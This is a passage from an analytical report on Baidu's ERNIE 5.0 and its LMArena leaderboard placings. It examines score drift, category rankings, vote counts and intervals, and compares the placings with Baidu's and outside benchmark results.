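Drift may have mattered more between March and October, when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about three points, from 1,448 to 1,445, and ERNIE fell by six. If Gemini's change is typical, about half of ERNIE's second drop was part of a general decline among older models. The remaining three points are small enough to be chance. But one model is weak evidence for a general trend, and the full dataset would give a much better estimate.

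Older models' scores could plausibly fall together. Their training data includes less about recent events, for example, and users keep asking about new things. Their opponents also change, which may shift their scores even though the fit allows for each opponent's strength. As the earlier example of A, B and C shows, one number per model cannot match every result exactly.

#### Changes in Arena's data processing

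LMArena has repeatedly changed which votes it counts. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits the number of votes counted for each of the most common 0.5% of prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Less than 4% of votes come from conversations that LMArena flags for trying to reveal a model's identity. It added the filter for abnormal voting patterns in September 2025.

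The overhaul of 13 January 2026 cannot easily explain ERNIE's later fall, because ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined the leaderboard afterwards and its first score should already reflect the more consistent filtering. The overhaul matters more for comparisons with the earlier previews, whose first scores came from the old system. Arena warned that scores based on few votes might change more than others.

Arena made a larger change on 12 May 2026. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it now began counting votes from these battles in the leaderboard. It gradually added the votes from the previous two months and warned that scores might shift slightly.

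Unlike the old votes, the new ones come from conversations that have already begun, so the models receive earlier messages. The prompts also tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions. Arena discards a battle if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from this source has a winner.

Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena corrected for both as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression. The regression then estimates the size of each effect and keeps it out of the models' scores. Without the second correction, companies whose models people often use for one-to-one chats would have had an unfair advantage over those with fewer users on the site.

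The new source had no effect on the drop from 1,460 to 1,452, because Arena did not count its votes until after March. It may have contributed to the later drop to 1,446 if ERNIE does worse on long, difficult prompts than on everyday ones. Readers can test this with the dataset by comparing ERNIE's score just before 12 May with its score in mid-June, after Arena had planned to finish adding the older votes, and checking whether similar models moved by the same amount.

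## How did it do in math, coding, expert questions and creative writing?

ERNIE-5.0-0110 came second in LMArena's math category in January 2026, behind GPT-5.2 (High). The Decoder and AI CERTs both reported this result, but neither gave its rank in any other category. According to AI CERTs, the math score was 1,487 and came from 315 votes, which is too few to tell second place from about fifteenth. By November 2026, at least 13 entries for models released before the January ranking stood above ERNIE in math. For coding, expert questions, creative writing and the professions, the best evidence is indirect and comes mostly from Arena's later rankings.

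### How LMArena sorts prompts into categories

For each category, LMArena ranks the models again using only the votes on that type of question. The same vote can count in several categories, so a vote on a difficult programming question can affect a model's place in the overall, coding and hard-prompt rankings.

On 16 October 2025, LMArena tightened the rule that selects prompts for its coding category. The old rule had let in prompts that only looked like code, such as text containing markdown (the symbols that mark headings and bold type). LMArena applied the new rule to old votes as well, which made the category smaller but more accurate. ERNIE-5.0-0110 arrived three months later, so it was ranked only under the new rule.

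On 5 November 2025 LMArena introduced a ranking called Arena Expert. Its existing category for hard prompts covered about a third of user prompts. The Expert set keeps only 5.5%, chosen for how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. LMArena said this separated the models more sharply. The prompts are expert-level, but the people voting on the answers may not be experts.

On the same day LMArena added eight occupational categories, which sort prompts by field of work. One is called Software & IT Services and another Mathematical. The other six cover medicine, law and government, business and finance, the sciences, writing and language, and entertainment, sport and the media.

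"Mathematical" is a different category from "Math", in which ERNIE came second. Math includes prompts based on the task, while Mathematical includes them based on the profession they belong to. An engineer's question about the load on a beam would probably count as Math but not Mathematical, and a question about which software statisticians use might count as Mathematical but not Math. Readers therefore can't infer much about a model's rank in one category from its rank in the other.

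The categories differ greatly in size. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes in its overall text ranking, including 726,401 in Math (about 8%) and 3,086,586 in Software & IT Services (33%). These shares allow an estimate of how many votes ERNIE had in each category in January and how wide its intervals were.

| Category | Share of the total | ERNIE's votes in January | 95% interval |
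|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 100% | 4,813 | ±9 |
| Hard prompts | about a third | about 1,600 | about ±17 |
| Software & IT Services | 33% | about 1,600 | about ±17 |
| Math | 8% | 315 | ±32 |
| Expert | 5.5% | about 265 | about ±42 |

The overall and math rows use AI CERTs' unconfirmed figures. The other rows are estimates from the rule of thumb given earlier. The software share may have been lower in January, because the votes Arena began counting in May are more often about coding.

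Scores from different categories are not on quite the same scale. Most leading models score higher in math than overall, so the 27-point gap between ERNIE's math and overall scores is not clear evidence of special strength in math. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon (High) had 1,537 in math and 1,520 overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) had 1,516 and 1,503. Across eight models near the top of both rankings, the average difference was about 13 points. That would account for about half of ERNIE's gap, and the other half is well within an interval of ±32.

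### Second place in math

The Decoder is the better source for the placing. Only AI CERTs gives the score, the interval and the vote count, but its article has serious errors elsewhere. Its math passage also mentions a rival called "DeepSeek-Math" with a score of 1,408, which is questionable because no model of that name appears among the older entries in Arena's math ranking of November 2026.

The three math figures for ERNIE are at least consistent with each other. The 315 votes are 6.5% of ERNIE's reported total, close to math's usual share. The rule of thumb gives ±38 for that many votes, a little wider than the reported ±32. Ties could explain the difference, because the rule ignores them and they make results less variable. About three ties in every ten votes would be enough, which is believable for math because two models often reach the same correct answer.

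ERNIE's math score had an interval of ±32, so it could have been anywhere from 1,455 to 1,519. In a sample of 315 votes, changing one vote from a loss to a win adds about two points. If about 15 of ERNIE's wins had been losses, its score would have been at the bottom of that range. ERNIE's deficit to Gemini 3 Pro in the overall scores would be equivalent to only about 13 votes in a sample of this size.

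#### Which places could it have held?

ERNIE could have been first in math. The 1,534 that AI CERTs gives GPT-5.2 (High) may be its math score. If so, GPT-5.2 was 47 points ahead of ERNIE and should have won about 57% of their math matchups. Under LMArena's method, ERNIE's best possible rank is below first only if GPT-5.2's whole interval lies above 1,519. That would require an interval narrower than ±15, which takes roughly 1,400 math votes. GPT-5.2 had been on the leaderboard for a month and probably had fewer.

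Still, GPT-5.2 (High) was probably stronger than ERNIE. Even if its interval was as wide as ERNIE's, the margin of error on the 47-point gap between them would be ±45 points. This assumes that AI CERTs' figure of 1,534 is a math score.

The worst rank in ERNIE's range is harder to estimate without the scores of the models below it. In the November 2026 math ranking, the top 15 entries were within 33 points of each other, from 1,504 to 1,537. If the models behind ERNIE in January were as close together, a loss of 32 points would have dropped it from second to about fifteenth. LMArena's method would put its worst rank even lower, because it also allows for the other models' intervals.

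#### What happened with more votes

By late October, ERNIE had 36,487 votes in total. If math made up its usual share, nearly 2,900 of those were math votes, about nine times as many as in January, which would give an interval of roughly ±12. ERNIE's later math placing is therefore much better evidence of its ability than the January placing that made the news.

Arena (2026) ranked ERNIE-5.0-0110 112th out of 410 models in math on 22 November. Most of the models above it were newer, so the raw rank exaggerates the fall. A fairer comparison leaves those out and counts only models that companies had released by mid-January. At least 13 such entries were ahead of ERNIE:

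- **Google:** Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.1 (High), GPT-5.2 (High), GPT-5 (High) and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025.
- **Anthropic:** both versions of Claude Opus 4.5, and the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.
- **xAI:** Grok 4.1 Thinking.
- **Moonshot:** Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo.

ERNIE was therefore 14th at best among the models of its time. In the full list, GPT-5 (High) was three places above it and the standard version of Claude Opus 4.1 was one place below. Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo was four places above, so ERNIE no longer ranked highest in math even among Chinese models from before the January ranking.

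GPT-5.2 (High) also fell, from first in the category in January to sixth at best among the same group of models in November, just behind GPT-5.1 (High). January's top two models had both joined the leaderboard within the previous month, and top-ranked early scores tend to fall, as ERNIE's overall score did.

Chance is probably the main reason for ERNIE's fall in math, though Arena's new source of votes and newer opponents may have played a part. The fall does not mean that Baidu's model became worse at math.

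Baidu seems to have improved the model's math before January. In the November ranking, the January build was 41 places above Preview-1203, the December preview, and 67 places above Preview-1022, the first preview. Both previews had fewer votes, so their exact places are uncertain. But in Software & IT Services, the January build was only 10 places above Preview-1203, which suggests that the last changes improved math more than answers about software.

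#### What the voters were judging

The math category covers whatever math questions users ask, which don't have to resemble competition problems. They may include homework, calculations to check, or requests for a simpler explanation of a proof. When both answers are correct, the vote depends on which is easier to follow. A user who doesn't know the solution may trust the more confident answer if the two disagree.

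AI CERTs adds that voters may prefer a long derivation to a short proof, an advantage that style control only partly removes. ERNIE's second place therefore reflects how much voters liked its mathematical answers, which is related to its ability to solve hard problems but not the same.

### How GPT-5.2 (High) could lead in math and miss the overall top ten

Math is a small part of the overall ranking. If math makes up 8% of a model's votes, and the model wins 57% of those and 48% of the rest against average opponents, it wins 48.7% overall. It would score about 49 points above those opponents in math but nine points below them overall.

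Without its math votes, ERNIE's overall score would have been only about two points lower, so its second place in math contributed very little to its eighth place overall.

GPT-5.2 (High) was weaker on software questions, which matter about four times as much as math. Arena (2026) ranked it 114th in Software & IT Services on 22 November, 17 places below ERNIE. In math, it ranked 38 places above ERNIE. The table gives the November ranks of several models that were available in January.

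| Entry | Math | Software & IT Services |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 56 | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 73 | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 74 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 75 | 66 |
| o3 | 90 | 142 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 98 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 132 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 109 | 144 |
| **ERNIE-5.0-0110** | **112** | **97** |
| GLM-4.7 | 120 | 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 69 |

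All four OpenAI models in the table did better in math, by 28 to 52 places. They all reason at length before answering, which seems to help more in math than elsewhere. GPT-5.1 is a good test because Arena ranks it at two settings. The High setting ranked 60 places above the standard one in math, but only 23 places above it in software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 47 places higher in math with thinking than without it, but just three places higher in software.

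A model that reasons at length can catch errors in a calculation, and voters may notice that its answer is right. Long reasoning helps less when several answers would be acceptable and the voter mostly cares about tone, clarity or completeness. GPT-5.2 (High) could therefore be the best model for one kind of question and ordinary for most others.

In the November figures, ERNIE ranked 15 places lower in math than in software, so they don't support calling it a math specialist. Small differences between these ranks mean little, though.

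### Coding answers and working web pages

LMArena judged programming in two ways in January 2026. One was the coding category of the text leaderboard, where users asked a programming question in the chat, read two replies and voted for one. They could run the code, but could also vote on the explanation alone.

Code Arena is a separate part of the site, where models build web pages and applications and users judge the results. LMArena's web development leaderboard, WebDev, has used votes from Code Arena since 12 November 2025. A model can explain a program clearly and still fail to build one that works, so the two rankings can differ greatly.

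GPT-5.2 (High), for example, was second on the WebDev leaderboard around the time of the January ranking, but by November at least 15 entries for models from before mid-January were above it in the chat-based Software & IT Services category. The dates differ, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Arena's log of additions has no Code Arena entry for ERNIE-5.0-0110 or any other version of ERNIE 5.0. It lists the January build only on the text leaderboard, and earlier previews on the text leaderboard and the one for questions about images. The log is not quite complete, since it omits the addition of Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, which appears in the November rankings. Still, an unrecorded Code Arena listing is unlikely, because the log includes four ERNIE 5.0 builds for text and none for web development.

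Other Chinese developers' models did join LMArena's WebDev leaderboard. LMArena added Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 on 22 December, nine days before it joined the text leaderboard, MiniMax-M2.1 on 29 December, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Thinking on 2 February. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were all there by mid-December. No public vote compares ERNIE 5.0 with any of these models on building a working web page.

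In February 2026, Arena split its WebDev ranking into simple single-file pages and multi-file applications. In July it added a ranking for complete applications, where models also use tools and work through several steps. The log doesn't list ERNIE 5.0 in any of these rankings either.

Neither The Decoder nor AI CERTs gave ERNIE's January rank in the coding category. The closest substitute is Software & IT Services, although it also includes software questions that involve no programming. ERNIE ranked 97th there in November 2026, behind the standard version of Claude Opus 4.1 in 91st place and ahead of GPT-5.1 (High) in 101st.

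Ten of the entries above ERNIE were for models released before mid-January: six from Anthropic, two from Google and two from xAI. ERNIE was therefore 11th at best within its own generation. It ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (High), GPT-5.2 (High) and GPT-5 (High), as well as GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and Qwen3-Max-Preview. Its lead over other Chinese models released before the ranking thus held up better in software than in math.

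ERNIE's Software & IT Services placing is probably the more reliable of its two from November. The category has a third of all votes, so ERNIE's interval there should be about ±6, half as wide as the one for math. The result also fits the overall ranking, where the same American companies were ahead of Baidu and OpenAI's best entry was close behind.

### Expert questions, creative writing and the professions

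Neither report included ERNIE's January placing in the Expert set, which would have been even less certain than its math placing. Expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, so ERNIE would have had about 265 expert votes and an interval of ±42 points. LMArena designed the set to separate models more sharply, but ERNIE had been listed for only one day and did not have enough votes for that to help.

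The record has the same gap for creative writing, even though Baidu had made creativity one of its aims for the model. The overall result is a weak guide because a model in eighth place must have satisfied voters across most of the common types of request, but could have ranked several places higher or lower in any one of them. The occupational category Writing, Literature, & Language is not a direct substitute either, since it can include questions about grammar, translation or a novel's plot as well as requests for a new story.

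The two reports also didn't give ERNIE's January placings in science, business, healthcare or law. Arena added a preview of ERNIE 5.0's successor, ERNIE 5.1, to the text leaderboard on 29 April 2026. traeai's *Ernie-5.1 from @ErnieforDevs lands at #13 in Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's announcement, ranks it 13th overall, the highest of any Chinese model at the time. It was first in Legal & Government, fourth in the business category and ninth in math.

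These placings belong to a different model, so they cannot fill in the missing results for January, but they show how far a category rank can be from the overall one. Arena presented them as the model's "strongest categories", and a list chosen that way tends to make any model look better than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of placing unusually high in any one small category by luck, its chance of doing so in at least one of 12 independent categories is about 72%. Real categories overlap, which lowers that figure, but the best result out of many is still a poor guide to typical performance.

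ERNIE's second place in math deserves the same caution, because it was the only category result that news reports picked out. Arena's public dataset has a category column, so a search for ernie-5.0-0110 in mid-January should give the model's original rank, score and interval in coding, expert questions, creative writing and each of the eight occupational fields.

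## Do tests with fixed answers give the same ranking?

Tests with fixed answers rank ERNIE 5.0 lower in math than LMArena does. ERNIE-5.0-0110 was second in LMArena's math category in January 2026, according to The Decoder. In fixed-answer tests that Baidu published three weeks later, ERNIE 5.0 came fourth of five models on one math competition and last on another. It did much better at recalling facts and following instructions. The main results from outside Baidu are for the November preview, and some are far lower than Baidu's.

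### Baidu's results on 21 text tests

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* compares ERNIE with two Google models, OpenAI's GPT-5 (High), and DeepSeek's V3.2-Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model. All scores are percentages, and the best in each row is in bold.

| Test | What the model has to do | ERNIE 5.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | **74.01** | 69.33 | 51.30 | 54.00 | 28.02 |
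| ChineseSimpleQA | The same, in Chinese | **86.03** | 84.08 | 75.10 | 76.50 | 72.37 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | 83.80 | 86.88 | **87.10** | 86.20 | 85.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from experts in many fields | 25.81 | **37.50** | 24.80 | 21.60 | 25.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 expert-level science questions | 86.36 | **91.90** | 85.70 | 86.40 | 82.40 |
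| AIME 2025 | Solve competition math problems | 89.06 | **95.00** | 94.60 | 88.00 | 93.10 |
| HMMT 2025 | Solve competition math problems, often harder | 79.58 | **93.33** | 93.30 | 81.20 | 86.67 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-contest problems | 76.21 | **86.34** | 81.70 | 72.90 | 81.06 |
| HumanEval+ | Write short Python functions | 94.48 | **95.12** | 92.70 | 94.50 | 90.80 |
| MBPP+ | Write basic Python programs | 82.54 | **86.21** | 83.10 | 73.80 | 81.48 |
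| ZebraLogic | Solve logic-grid puzzles | 96.50 | 95.50 | **98.80** | 92.90 | 97.60 |
| BBEH | Solve a mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 66.63 | **78.80** | 69.00 | 68.80 | 67.04 |
| IFEval | Obey rules a program can check, such as a word limit | 93.35 | 92.24 | **94.10** | 89.50 | 91.87 |
| MultiChallenge | Keep to earlier instructions and facts in a long conversation | **65.98** | 62.50 | 58.30 | 51.50 | 42.43 |
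| Multi-IF | Obey checkable rules over several turns, in several languages | **85.56** | 81.15 | 70.00 | 76.10 | 71.17 |
| TAU2-Bench | Handle simulated customer service with software tools | 78.79 | **85.40** | 80.10 | 56.20 | 80.30 |
| ACEBench (English) | Choose and call the right tools | **87.70** | 80.90 | 79.30 | 80.90 | 81.40 |
| ACEBench (Chinese) | The same, in Chinese | **89.60** | 85.00 | 83.60 | 87.50 | 83.40 |
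| BFCL v4 | Make correct calls to outside software | 66.47 | **68.14** | 61.60 | 52.30 | 61.18 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Find obscure facts on the Chinese web | 64.71 | 63.67 | 61.90 | 28.70 | **65.00** |
| SpreadSheetBench | Edit spreadsheets | 40.08 | **55.36** | 34.00 | 27.70 | 35.29 |

ERNIE came first in six tests and last in three. Its record depends heavily on the kind of test. The next table counts how many times ERNIE beat each rival in the ten tests from MMLU-Pro to BBEH and in the other 11.

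| Rival | Exams, math, coding and logic: ERNIE's wins out of 10 | Facts, instructions and tools: ERNIE's wins out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 11 |

ERNIE looks about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first group alone, but looks like the best of the five on the second alone.

Baidu writes that ERNIE "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High) on most general reasoning, math and coding tests. Even if a score within one point counts as a match, the claim holds only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ERNIE matched or beat Gemini on seven of the ten tests, DeepSeek on five and GPT-5 on four. Baidu acknowledges a "moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests.

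In coding, ERNIE fell further behind Gemini 3 Pro as the tests got harder. It trailed by less than one point on HumanEval+, about four on MBPP+, and ten on LiveCodeBench, where it came fourth. GPT-5 (High) also beat it on LiveCodeBench, by more than five points. LMArena's voters preferred ERNIE, placing it 47 ranks above GPT-5 (High) in the Software & IT Services category in November 2026. The two results can both be right, because many software questions are nothing like programming contest problems.

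#### How far to trust the table

Baidu ran the comparison on its own system, ERNIE-Eval, and had an interest in ERNIE doing well. A company can choose which tests to include, how to word the prompts and how long its model may reason. The math results are more believable because Baidu had nothing to gain from making ERNIE look weak.

The rivals' scores may not all come from the same round of testing. All 42 scores for GPT-5 (High) and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a zero in the second decimal place, while most of ERNIE's and Gemini 3 Pro's do not. Baidu probably took those 42 scores from published results or an earlier set of tests. Wizwand's *Reasoning Score on AIME 2025*, a collection of benchmark results, lists the same AIME scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 (High) and DeepSeek V3.2 as Baidu's table. If Baidu copied scores from elsewhere, small differences between models may only reflect different test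 conditions.

The table also has no results for any Claude or Grok model, GPT-5.1, or GPT-5.2, which would have been among the most useful comparisons. Baidu had time to include GPT-5.1, since the table covers Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five days after it, and DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December.

The omission of GPT-5.1 is especially unfortunate because LMArena's voters had rated it about equal to ERNIE. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* gives GPT-5.1 Thinking 94.0% on AIME 2025, about five points above ERNIE's score in Baidu's table, and 88.1% on GPQA, about two points above. This source may be unreliable, however, because it lists ERNIE at 39% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Baidu reports 25.81%.

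### How large is the gap in math?

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. According to Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, the 2025 test set has 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. A guess is therefore very unlikely to be correct. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the set normally used for AI models also has 30 problems.

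ERNIE's scores match 855 correct answers out of 960 on AIME and 764 out of 960 on HMMT, so Baidu probably had ERNIE attempt each test's 30 problems 32 times and averaged the results. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual attempts, but the scores still depend on which problems the organisers set.

On average, ERNIE solved 26.7 of the 30 AIME problems and 23.9 of the 30 HMMT problems. The totals for the two contests are easier to compare than the percentages:

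| Model | Average number solved out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 50.6 |

ERNIE's last place on HMMT means little by itself, because ERNIE was half a problem behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six-problem gap to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 is more serious. ERNIE missed more than nine of the 60 problems, while those two models each missed fewer than four.

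### Why did voters rank ERNIE's math so highly?

Luck in the January vote probably explains much of the difference between ERNIE's math rankings in Arena and in competitions, since that vote reportedly included only 315 math comparisons for ERNIE. In Arena's math ranking of November 2026, which used far more votes, ERNIE was below Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High), as it was in the competition totals.

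GPT-5 (High) solved nearly six more competition problems than ERNIE, but voters put it only three places higher in the November ranking. Luck in the first 315 votes can't explain this important difference between the ranking and the tests.

#### Easier questions

LMArena's math category includes easier questions as well as competition problems. Both models usually get the easier ones right, so those questions rarely separate the stronger model from the weaker one.

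A simple model of voting shows how much this matters. Suppose that voters always choose the correct answer when only one model is right, and split evenly when both are right or both are wrong. Then:

Stronger model's win rate = 50% + half the difference in accuracy

On HMMT problems, GPT-5 (High) is nearly 14 percentage points more accurate than ERNIE, so it would win about 57% of the votes, equivalent to a lead of 48 Arena points. On AIME problems, the lead would be about 19 Arena points. If users asked questions that GPT-5 answered correctly 99% of the time and ERNIE 98% of the time, the lead would be less than four Arena points, even if voters never made a mistake.

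Easier questions can therefore almost hide a clear difference in ability. Arena's public dataset allows a partial check. If this explanation is right, ERNIE should do worse against GPT-5 (High) in the Expert category than in the math category. The check is only partial because expert questions cover other subjects too.

#### Clearer or more pleasant answers

A preference for clear explanations can lead voters to rank the weaker model higher, while easier questions can only explain why they saw little difference between the two models.

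None of Baidu's 21 tests measures how clearly ERNIE explains a solution, so there is no direct evidence that clear explanations won it votes. But the rankings of OpenAI's models show that something other than tested ability can make a large difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have effectively the same score (150.0 and 149.8) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Yet in Arena's November rankings, GPT-5.1 (High) was 36 places above GPT-5 (High) in math and 43 places above it in software.

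OpenAI had promised that GPT-5.1 would have "a more pleasant personality", in VentureBeat's words. The index doesn't measure personality, and style control doesn't correct for tone. GPT-5.1 may also have improved in other ways that the index misses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, voters seem to have liked GPT-5 (High) less than its test scores would predict, which may partly explain ERNIE's near-tie with it in math.

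#### Different versions of ERNIE

Baidu calls the tested model "ERNIE 5.0" and gives no build number. If it tested an older build than the one on LMArena, the January model could be better at math than the table suggests. Arena's November ranking put the January build well above the previews in math, which suggests that Baidu improved the model over the winter.

This is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, measured 85% on AIME 2025 for the original November preview, about four points below Baidu's figure of 89.06%. If ERNIE's HMMT score rose by another four points, it would still be almost ten points behind GPT-5 (High).

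#### What Baidu trained it for

ERNIE's weakness in competitions seems to come from the later stages of its training. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* also compares base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ERNIE's base model beat DeepSeek's on all 22 tests in that comparison, including MATH, a set of competition math problems (73.89% against 65.70%), and LiveCodeBench (31.94% against 24.90%).

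After the later training, DeepSeek was ahead on AIME, HMMT and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning must have added more of this kind of ability than Baidu's did. Baidu says it aimed for "robust and balanced capability development" and did not push hard on competition-style tasks. The base-model scores are consistent with that, though a company might well say the same to excuse a poor result. A model trained this way would tend to do better with ordinary users than on such tasks.

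### Do facts and instruction-following win votes?

ERNIE's 74.01% on SimpleQA was the highest of the five models, nearly five points above Gemini 3 Pro and more than 20 above GPT-5 (High). Its size may be one reason. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 gave the most correct answers on its own test of factual recall, and suggested that Grok's 3 trillion parameters might have helped. In Baidu's base-model results, rank also matched total parameters on all four knowledge tests, with ERNIE's base model first, Moonshot's Kimi K2 second and DeepSeek's model last.

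Baidu writes that the later training raised ERNIE's already strong results on SimpleQA and ChineseSimpleQA, but the ChineseSimpleQA score fell from 90.09% to 86.03%. The test conditions differed slightly, since the base model was given ten worked examples before each question.

A model should gain some votes for factual accuracy, but fewer than it deserves, because voters often can't tell when an answer is wrong. An answer with many specific details may look better even if the details are wrong.

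A failure to follow instructions is easier to see, because someone who asks for 100 words and gets 300 needs no expertise to notice. LMArena users can also continue a conversation before voting, so a model should benefit from remembering instructions in earlier messages. MultiChallenge and Multi-IF measure this ability, and ERNIE came first in both. It beat GPT-5 (High) by more than 15 points on Multi-IF.

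The rankings give this idea only limited support. Arena's November software ranking put Gemini 3 Pro first, followed by ERNIE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High). SimpleQA and Multi-IF both give the same order, except that ERNIE and Gemini 3 Pro swap places. LiveCodeBench matches less well because it puts GPT-5 (High) second. But four models can easily fall into a similar order by chance, and in math the voters' order is very different from the order on SimpleQA or Multi-IF.

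ERNIE may also be weak at following unfamiliar instructions. Artificial Analysis gave the November preview only 41.4% on IFBench, which uses 58 kinds of checkable rule chosen to differ from those models usually train on. Baidu reported that ERNIE scored 93.35% on IFEval, an older test of the same skill. But all five models in Baidu's table scored at least 89% on IFEval, so the test no longer separates them well. Developers can also train models on rules similar to those in IFEval. The preview's IFBench score suggests that ERNIE had learned the familiar rules better than the general skill of following instructions.

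### What did outside tests find?

Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* gives the tested version's release date as 13 November 2025, which makes it about two months older than the build in the January ranking. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* reproduces the scores as of 26 March 2026. Some are missing a decimal point, such as 777% for GPQA, but the rounded figures in Opper's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* make the intended numbers clear.

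| Test | Baidu, "ERNIE 5.0" | Artificial Analysis, November preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.80 | 83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.36 | 77.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.81 | 12.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.06 | 85 |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.21 | 81.2 |

The two sets of results agree closely on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond they differ by about 17 of the 198 questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam Baidu's figure is twice as high. Those differences are too large to be due to chance. Baidu may have improved the model between November and February, or it may have tested the model under more favorable conditions. Only an outside test of the later build could distinguish between these explanations.

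The result is reversed on LiveCodeBench, where the older preview scored five points higher in the outside test. Baidu used problems from August 2024 to May 2025, and a different selection could easily produce a gap of that size. CloudPrice's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* ranks the preview 12th on LiveCodeBench among the models it lists, compared with 20th on AIME and 115th on IFBench. Competition coding may therefore have been a greater strength than Baidu's table suggests.

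In math, results from outside Baidu support the company's own. The preview scored 85% on AIME 2025, 12 points below Gemini 3 Flash and 14 below GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting, which had the best score Artificial Analysis recorded. LMArena voters also ranked GPT-5.2 (High) first in math in January, but ERNIE's distance from the leader was different in the votes than on the tests.

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, on which the preview scored 29.1. GPT-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 on the version introduced in January 2026, and ERNIE's score probably comes from the same version. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the index from time to time, and Opper lists a score of 14.3 for the same preview under a different version. The two ERNIE scores are not comparable, so the lower one does not mean that the model got worse.

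A score of 6.7% on a test of reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens helped lower the preview's index score. CloudPrice ranks the preview 199th on that test. The result is so far below its other scores that a technical problem, such as the service cutting off long inputs, could plausibly explain it. Even a score of 60% would have raised a simple average of ten tests by only about five points, leaving the preview far behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Short questions on LMArena would not have revealed this weakness.

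### The tool-calling fault

Shortly after the November launch, a developer who posts as Lisan al Gaib asked ERNIE 5.0 for SVG images, which a model draws by writing code. The model kept calling software tools even after the developer explicitly told it not to. Until then, the developer had been impressed by Baidu's benchmark scores. The developer blamed either the model's reinforcement learning or the chat site and its system prompt (the hidden instructions that a site gives a model before the user's message).

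Baidu's support account replied within hours, VentureBeat reported. It called the problem "a known bug", said that certain syntax could consistently trigger it, and advised users to reword their prompts until Baidu fixed it. A fault with such a specific trigger is not good evidence that ERNIE was generally bad at following instructions, but it does show how a model can score well on tool use and still be frustrating to work with. ACEBench, where ERNIE later came first in both languages, mainly tests whether a model picks the right tool and calls it correctly, which is a different skill from leaving tools alone when asked.

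The fault may not have affected the LMArena votes. If it came from Baidu's chat site, people using the model through LMArena would not have seen it. A fault in the model itself could have affected votes on the early preview, but Baidu had two months to correct it before the January build appeared. Neither VentureBeat nor *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* gives a date for the fix.

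## Could the way models are entered and tuned have raised its placing?

Selective entry and tuning could have raised ERNIE 5.0's score, though probably by only a few points. LMArena lets companies test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Picking the best of four equally good versions would add about five points by luck, which is roughly ERNIE-5.0-0110's lead over the next entry in January 2026. Tuning a model to please voters could add more, but that effect is harder to measure. There is no public evidence that Baidu acted improperly, and its American rivals had the same opportunities.

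### The four ERNIE 5.0 entries

Four versions of ERNIE 5.0 joined the text leaderboard in less than ten weeks. The dates below come from Arena's changelog, and the scores are the first that news sites reported.

| Entry | Joined | First reported score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022 | 7 November 2025 | 1,432 ±13 | 2,132 |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1103 | 9 December 2025 | – | – |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1203 | 22 December 2025 | 1,451 | – |
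| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 14 January 2026 | 1,460 ±9 (interval unconfirmed) | 4,813 (unconfirmed) |

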